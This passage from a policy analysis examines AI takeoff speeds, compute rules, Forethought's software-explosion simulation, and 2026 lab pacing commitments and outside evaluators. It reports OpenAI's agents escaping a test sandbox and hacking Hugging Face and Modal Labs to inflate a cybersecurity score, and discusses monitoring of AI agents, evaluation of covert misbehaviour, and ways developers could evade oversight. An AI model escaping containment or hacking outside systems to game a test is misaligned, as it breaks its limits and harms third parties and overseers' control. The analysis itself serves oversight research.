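| Stock grows 2.5-fold each year | 26% | 60% | 84% |
| Sales stay at their 2025 level | 18% | 40% | 57% |

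Ignoring retirements makes little difference. Epoch AI also ignores them in its totals, because old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock.

In an eight-month takeoff, a rule that began on the first day would cover only 37% of running chips by the end, assuming threefold annual growth and the three-month delay. After six years of the same growth, it would cover more than 99%.

Rules that cover a high percentage of AI chips can still leave out a large amount of compute, because the older, exempt chips remain. If the total stock tripled each year for two years, the exempt chips would make up only 11% of it, but they would still equal 20 million H100s, more than eleven times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That might be acceptable if the purpose were to slow the growth of the largest developers, but not if it were to ensure that nobody could train a model of a given size unobserved.

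Labs that grow faster than the industry would come under the rule sooner. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so about three-quarters of what it had in December was less than a year old. But a lab could avoid the rule by renting old chips, like those Anthropic rented at Colossus 1, and the exemption would make such chips more valuable.

Legislators would also have to define a sale. Nvidia often delivers to companies that assemble servers, and the chips may reach a data centre weeks or months later. If the rule applied to Nvidia's first sale, it would miss chips already in assemblers' warehouses. Applying it at installation would cover those chips, but would require inspectors or reports from many more companies. Announcing either rule in advance would encourage buyers to stock up before it began.

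### Whether two labs will take most of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The labs do have the money to grow. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

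If this happened during a slow takeoff, rules for two labs and their suppliers could cover most of the world's AI compute, but the rules would still miss a small developer with better algorithms or a stolen model.

The labs cannot outgrow the industry indefinitely, since their share of its computing power cannot exceed 100%. Once they had nearly all of it, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks spending could more than double every year only if AI began to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

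More recent data do not settle whether compute is concentrating. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available by mid-2026, nearly twice its December total, even after SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, the compute that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world total grew at that slower rate while OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling theirs each year, their share would double in about eighteen months. But their growth would probably slow too, because every lab would be bidding for the same chips.

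## A software-driven takeoff on chips already installed

A rule on new chips would do little in a software intelligence explosion, because the leading developer could keep improving its AI on the chips it already had. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simulation to estimate how fast that improvement could be.

### How the simulation works

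The simulation starts when a developer begins using AI that can do everything its human researchers do. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and that every system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. It also assumes that the number of chips stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check that they are safe or assess legal risk.

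The AI systems then look for better software, which here includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Software "doubles" when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips would. Each doubling gives the developer twice the research labour to find the next one, but the next one also takes more work because the easiest improvements are gone.

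Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two systems need three months to write the next six papers, then four systems need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, two systems write the next three in a month and a half, and every doubling is quicker than the one before.

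The simulation captures this with a number *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The time for each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer, and if *r* is exactly 1, the doubling time stays the same. The other number, *p*, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Forethought's median for *p* is 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only about 23% faster, because some would duplicate each other's work and all would share the same chips for experiments. A low *p* makes both acceleration and deceleration more gradual.

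Forethought assumes that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months. Its median estimate is that full automation would make software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take about 11.4 days. The table applies the formula from that starting point, with *p* at 0.3 and *r* held constant.

| Returns *r* | First doubling (days) | Second | Third | Tenth | Ten doublings in total |
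|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 40 | 230 |
| 1.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 114 |
| 1.2 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 98 |
| 2.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 70 |

At the recent pace of four doublings a year, ten doublings would take two and a half years. Even with *r* at 0.6, where the takeoff slows down over time, software would double about a dozen times in the first year.

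If *r* stayed at 2.4, the time per doubling would shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into 100 days. Since software can't improve forever on fixed chips, Forethought lowers *r* by a constant amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what the chips can do. In a run that starts with *r* at 1.2, *r* falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit, and progress slows from then on.

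### The estimates and the results

Forethought ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the four inputs at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

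In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. When the period was four months instead of one year, about 40% of runs had at least three years of progress and about 10% had at least ten.

A "year of progress" means a year of progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes about half of that progress to growing compute. Since the simulated developer can improve only its software, it needs six years' worth of software improvement, or 24 doublings, to make three years of progress. That would raise effective compute about 1,000-fold. For comparison, developers took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

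These probabilities assume that AI has already automated its own research and that nobody intervenes. Forethought stresses that they are only as reliable as their inputs. For the initial speed-up, it drew on a survey of just five AI researchers, whose answers implied that software progress would become about ten times as fast. Other methods gave speed-ups of 15, 21 and 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median because less capable AI will probably have found the easy improvements before full automation arrives. The estimate of the distance to the limit is largely guesswork, because it depends on how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain does, and nobody has built anything close to such a machine.

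Forethought derives its median for *r* by adjusting an estimate from Epoch AI, which found that in computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought multiplies this by 2, because efficient training also allows more capable models, and by about 1.45 for improvements that come after the main training run, which gives roughly 4. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse as a technology matures.

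The conclusion is sensitive to the factor of 2, which is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, *r* would be almost exactly 1, and the median run would not accelerate. The estimate that software progress would probably accelerate is therefore weak evidence. The estimate that progress would be fast for a while is stronger because it depends mostly on the initial speed-up.

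Forethought also tried allowing for the time it takes to train each new model, which hardly changed the results. In a second variation, where AI took over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but this variation also used more favourable values for *r* and for the distance to the limit.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

Sceptics argue that AI researchers would have to run experiments to find better algorithms, and that the fixed number of chips would limit how many they could run. As ideas became harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments, so a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

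Epoch AI gave this objection a more precise form, which Tom Davidson of Forethought examines in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It borrows a formula that economists use for factories. If *L* is research labour and *K* is compute, both set to 1 today, the pace of software progress is

pace = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how well labour can stand in for compute. When ρ is below zero, extra labour helps less and less, and the pace cannot exceed a ceiling. The next table applies the formula with compute fixed.

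| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times today's | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, progress on the same chips could never reach six times today's speed, however many AI systems worked on it. Diminishing returns would then slow it again.

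Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He also finds the limits they imply on the speed of progress hard to believe. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early, and he thinks together these would make progress at least ten times as fast.

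Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms let developers run more experiments on the same chips. If a developer can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on such models. Algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though, according to Davidson, the world's capacity to run experiments close to the size of the largest models fell. It fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter and that better algorithms don't make them more numerous.

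That record is evidence against a strict dependence on large experiments. It does not settle what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because compute for smaller experiments was growing rapidly over the same period. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute would become a serious constraint only late in the explosion. He puts the chance that effective compute rises 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. The value of ρ within that range matters even early on, since 1,000 times the labour would make the pace tenfold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0. Forethought's simulation sets ρ at zero. It allows for bottlenecks by including initial speed-ups as low as 2, but 60% is too high if ρ is well below zero.

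### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for economists to ask whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. It describes each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If the product of the elasticities around the loop is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. For example, elasticities of 2, 0.5 and 0.8 multiply to 0.8, so the acceleration dies out. If the second rose to 0.7, the product would be 1.12 and progress would accelerate.

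To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from the time savings AI engineers report that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

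The 9% describes a period in which people still do much of the research, so it does not contradict Forethought's median *r* of 1.2, which applies after AI has taken over all of it. The estimate is also very rough, since it depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a note for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration a first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

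Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. They also distinguish between narrow abilities, such as optimising code, and the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities might take off while the broad ones lag far behind, at least for a time.

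The most detailed figures from inside a developer come from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published an R&D Automation Index, which grades research tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4 AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

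Claude graded its own work, which is an obvious weakness in the method. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. The rise since February is too large to be noise, but an outside assessor might have put the August figure considerably higher or lower.

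The index also does not measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI speeds up the remaining work too, but people still have to check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because each additional agent brings more waste and repetition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

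So the evidence points to a rapid rise in how much research AI does, but not yet to a self-sustaining takeoff. The pace of progress alone is a poor warning sign of a takeoff, which is a reason for governments not to wait until progress visibly speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates a "reproduction number" for AI improvements, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, and shows that it can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because developers are buying more chips.

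### Rules that miss it

Forethought's simulation assumes that no more chips arrive once the takeoff starts, so even a worldwide ban on chip sales from the first day would not change its results. In practice, new chips would keep arriving without a ban and would speed up the takeoff further, so a ban could prevent that extra speedup. Controls that began years earlier would do more, because they would reduce the number of chips a developer had when the takeoff started.

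A threshold for individual training runs misses most of the activity for a different reason. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The total is approximate because it comes from investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter.

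Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern as OpenAI. Both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs would buy about 2 × 10^27 operations, at $2 an hour for an H100 running at a quarter of its rated speed. That is about twenty times the threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 order, though the true figure may have been closer to ten times because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A developer could divide that total into a thousand experiments, each at 2% of the threshold or less, and report none of them.

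Better software would also make the threshold obsolete. After three years' worth of software progress on fixed chips, a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model that had previously needed 10^28. Training that model would then take well under the limit instead of a hundred times more than it. Even at the ordinary pace of progress, newer models do not always use more compute. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

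### Rules that reach running chips

A rule for this kind of takeoff has to apply to what developers do with the chips they already have. The least intrusive version would require them to report how they use AI internally. Forethought suggests that companies continuously measure their software progress, share the results with trusted outsiders, and test each new system's ability to do AI research before using it.

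Much of the information a regulator would need already exists. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal research platform at any one time in August 2026, and software checked every action before it took effect. Anthropic could also report how it divided its research compute, with about 6% going to safety work in one week in July. Providing such figures to a regulator would add little cost for the company, though the regulator would need a way to verify them. Anthropic's monitoring system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine only about 50 of them.

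Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on running AI models for their own research. Without it, no outsider can tell how quickly automated labour is growing relative to experiments and human staff. They ask companies to publish this spending, the training compute of recent models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A legal duty to report all three would apply to very few companies.

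Reports would have to be frequent. With the median speed-up and an *r* of 1.2, software productivity would double eight or nine times in three months, so by the time a regulator read a quarterly report, the system in use could be hundreds of times more productive than the one the report described.

Forethought also proposes that companies agree not to let AI push software progress past a set limit, such as five times its recent pace, unless they have strong security, safeguards against misaligned AI and outside approval for major decisions. In the median simulation, progress becomes eight times as fast on the day research is fully automated. To stay under the limit, a company would have to slow down before that day, so someone would have to predict the jump from the performance of weaker systems.

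A regulator could instead cap the chips a developer may use for automated research. The cap would be most effective if compute is the main constraint on progress, which is also when a software explosion is least likely. If Epoch AI's sceptics are right that compute is the main constraint, the pace of progress would fall almost in proportion to the compute available for experiments. With the simulation's median values, however, cutting automated labour by 90% would only halve the pace, and cutting compute for experiments by 90% as well would leave about a quarter of the original pace. The developer would also recover the lost labour after a little more than three doublings of software efficiency, unless the cap became stricter over time.

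To enforce a cap, inspectors would need to distinguish AI agents doing research from those answering customers' questions, and the two may look much the same. About half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, so a developer could hide a lot of research by labeling it as customer use. Inspectors could get the total from chip-hour records and compare it with the developer's internal logs and its records of customer traffic. The logs would be harder to check because the developer writes them.

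The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks and the main outside suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic (Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave) add up to only nine companies. In a short takeoff with one clear leader, the rule might have to cover just that developer and whoever supplied its chips.

The list would stay that short only as long as the improved software stayed secret. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, anyone who obtained the software could use the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to train a model that had once needed a million. A rival might not need to steal the code. As Denain and Wu note, most of the cost of a frontier model goes to finding out what works, and a competitor who learns this can skip much of the search.

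## The pacing commitments of the leading AI labs in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies promised to let outsiders inspect them, and Anthropic also slowed some of its work. No law required either step. The results give some idea of how well a rule for a handful of developers might work in a short takeoff, when there would be no time to negotiate one that covered more.

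### From a staff letter to a White House accord

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

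Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
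2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, and to use that time to make models safer.

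OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this reply did not commit him to any particular policy. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, according to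 Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of these four commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models or how many chips it may use, so a company could keep all four during a fast takeoff without slowing down.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic brought in six METR employees on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly but may not reveal the redacted material.

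The first results came out on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable because a rule for a few companies works only while few can reach the frontier. But the redactions also mean that the public and rival labs have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

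OpenAI took longer and offered less, signing agreements on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Each evaluator gets the access its assessment needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this clearly less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

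Formal access is of limited use to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

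Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic already runs a joint business group with Accenture and is paying it to be one of these evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should do this work.

### What stopped during the pauses

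Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had no embedded evaluators at the time, so outsiders largely had to rely on the company's account of what had stopped. A training pause also leaves a lot of hardware running, including the chips that serve users.

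Anthropic described its own measures in more detail on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) It had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it was better at detecting misuse. The release pause came within weeks of two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* dates to earlier in November.

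The Straits Times reports that no security incident caused the training delay, and that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that dozens of technical staff had moved from capability teams to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. These measures took time and staff away from capability work, but Anthropic calls them experiments and has not committed to them permanently.

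A company that postpones pretraining can still use its chips for experiments, for further training of existing models, or for customers. Anthropic had a strong reason to keep its chips in use, since six weeks of the capacity it rents from SpaceX cost about $1.7 billion. If final training runs take as small a share of research compute at Anthropic as they did at OpenAI, most of Anthropic's research could have continued at full speed.

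A delay in pretraining is fairly easy to check, because the cloud company that owns the chips would probably notice a large run. But the accord doesn't require cloud companies to report one. The public is relying on Amodei's word, though METR's team could contradict him if he is wrong.

### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic's other measure addresses the feedback loop. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model immediately for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

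How much this slows progress depends on how long each generation of models takes to develop. The table shows the worst case for the developer, in which work on the next model cannot begin until the wait is over.

| Development time per model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.08 times as long | 1.33 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 months | 1.23 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
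| 2 weeks | 2 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |

The actual effect would be smaller because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Still, a fixed wait slows a fast takeoff proportionally more than a slow one, which is useful in a rule that legislators have to write in advance. The wait also limits how many generations of models can each help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

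However, the wait would not stop the previous model from finding better algorithms. A developer could also release improvements in steps too small to count as advancing the frontier, or describe capability research as safety research. To catch this, an inspector would have to know which model version each research agent was running and why. Someone with METR's access might learn this, but a cloud company would not learn it by counting chip-hours.

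### How rivals weaken a promise

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. The new policy does not require a pause when a rival is level with Anthropic, which is when the old pledge would have been hardest to keep.

The obvious rationale for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the dangerous system instead. But if every lab reserves the right to continue unless it is well ahead, none has to stop when they are close together. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That sentence includes no condition about rivals, and it is unclear how it fits with the February policy.

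Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. In his November essay, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader with a two-month lead that loses six weeks would have about two and a half weeks left if the runner-up kept its pace. While Anthropic waited, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

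Competition probably also explains why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60. The Straits Times attributes the gap to investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had fallen below the offer price. They rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't mind a short delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

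Amodei believes competition can also spread safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's response to the promise about evaluators partly supports this. It matched the promise almost immediately, when doing so required no sacrifice, but then delivered a weaker version. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy the waiting period too, but that would require a greater sacrifice.

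A promise that takes effect only if others make the same promise would remove much of the risk of going first. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had already proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. The obstacle is partly that competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. So far the US government has offered the companies a page of safety practices, and the president has praised their "self-policing".

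### Who is missing

The accord's six signatories are the five labs whose compute Epoch AI tracks and the company that makes most of their chips. They cover the American frontier well, but Chinese labs, most open-weight developers, and the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave have not signed.

In an eight-month takeoff, most of the absent developers would matter little. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A Chinese lab six months behind would begin its own takeoff two months before the leader finished, and one a year behind would begin only after the leader had finished. Open-weight developers, about four months behind, would begin halfway through the leader's takeoff.

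Amodei hopes a slowdown will gain a year or two, which is longer than the lead he thinks American labs have over China. If American labs stood still for a year and Chinese labs kept their pace, the Chinese labs would catch up or move ahead. They might slow too, because some of their progress comes from copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), all of which should lengthen China's lag. Even so, an agreement among American labs looks much better suited to a delay of weeks or months than to one of years.

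If takeoff lasts several years, every group outside the accord could reach the capability level at which today's leading labs began to worry, and so could companies that do not exist yet. The accord would then cover only the companies that were at the frontier in September 2026.

The four cloud companies are perhaps the agreement's most serious omission in a short takeoff, because they could either confirm a pause or undo it by renting the spare chips to a competitor. Including them would make the agreement harder to evade and would require few extra inspectors.

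### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking about AI. Amodei applauds this in a footnote to his second essay.

A hotline can help prevent misunderstandings without limiting anyone's chips or training runs or requiring inspectors. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese government systems as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and an early call from Washington might help. Such a call could be very useful in a fast takeoff, when each government would already fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. But each government would have to believe what it heard, and a caller with something to hide could lie.

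Agreement on the pace of AI is much further off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Global Times's reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei supports stricter chip controls. Those controls protect the lead that makes it safer for American labs to slow down, but they also give China less reason to slow down with them.

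### Whether small agreements are worth making

The main advantage of a small agreement is speed. METR's first report appeared 54 days after Amodei's promise. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time, let alone hire inspectors and get them into the labs. A small agreement also needs few evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right, but more funding could solve this. Ten times as many evaluators at each of the five labs would be 300 people.

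More evaluators would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators can more easily confirm that a company has postponed a training run than that its next model is safe. This is a reason to use them to verify a pause, which so far is not their main job.

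Critics object that these commitments have no legal force. Anthropic can end its experiments, and OpenAI can decline to renew a four-month arrangement. A public promise is harder to break quietly when inspectors are on site, and the accord anticipates that governments may later write its terms into law. But a company is most likely to break its promise when it expects to win a takeoff, and embarrassment may then do little to deter it.

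A related worry is that small agreements leave too much power with the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that established labs will write rules that shut out newcomers, and that nobody will restrain the regulator. These objections are strongest against agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and weaker against inspection, which gives outsiders information that only the companies had before. The risk to newcomers also depends on whom a rule exempts. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small developer would have no new duties until it caught up.

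Other critics think the approach is too timid. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a full pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this is an argument against a pause by American companies alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether the disagreement is about coverage and verification, or whether he objects to a pause because it would delay the benefits of AI, which better inspection would not resolve.

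Amodei now says that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution. His proposed law would make the evaluators and the waiting period legally mandatory, and would let a regulator or licensed testers block a model's release or training. It would also set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The new Democratic-majority Congress may be more receptive, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump could still veto the bill.

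## US state laws that cover only large AI developers

While Amodei asks Congress for a federal law, three states have already imposed legal duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's main duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because anyone who sells an advanced model nationwide will also sell it in those states.

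### Two tests

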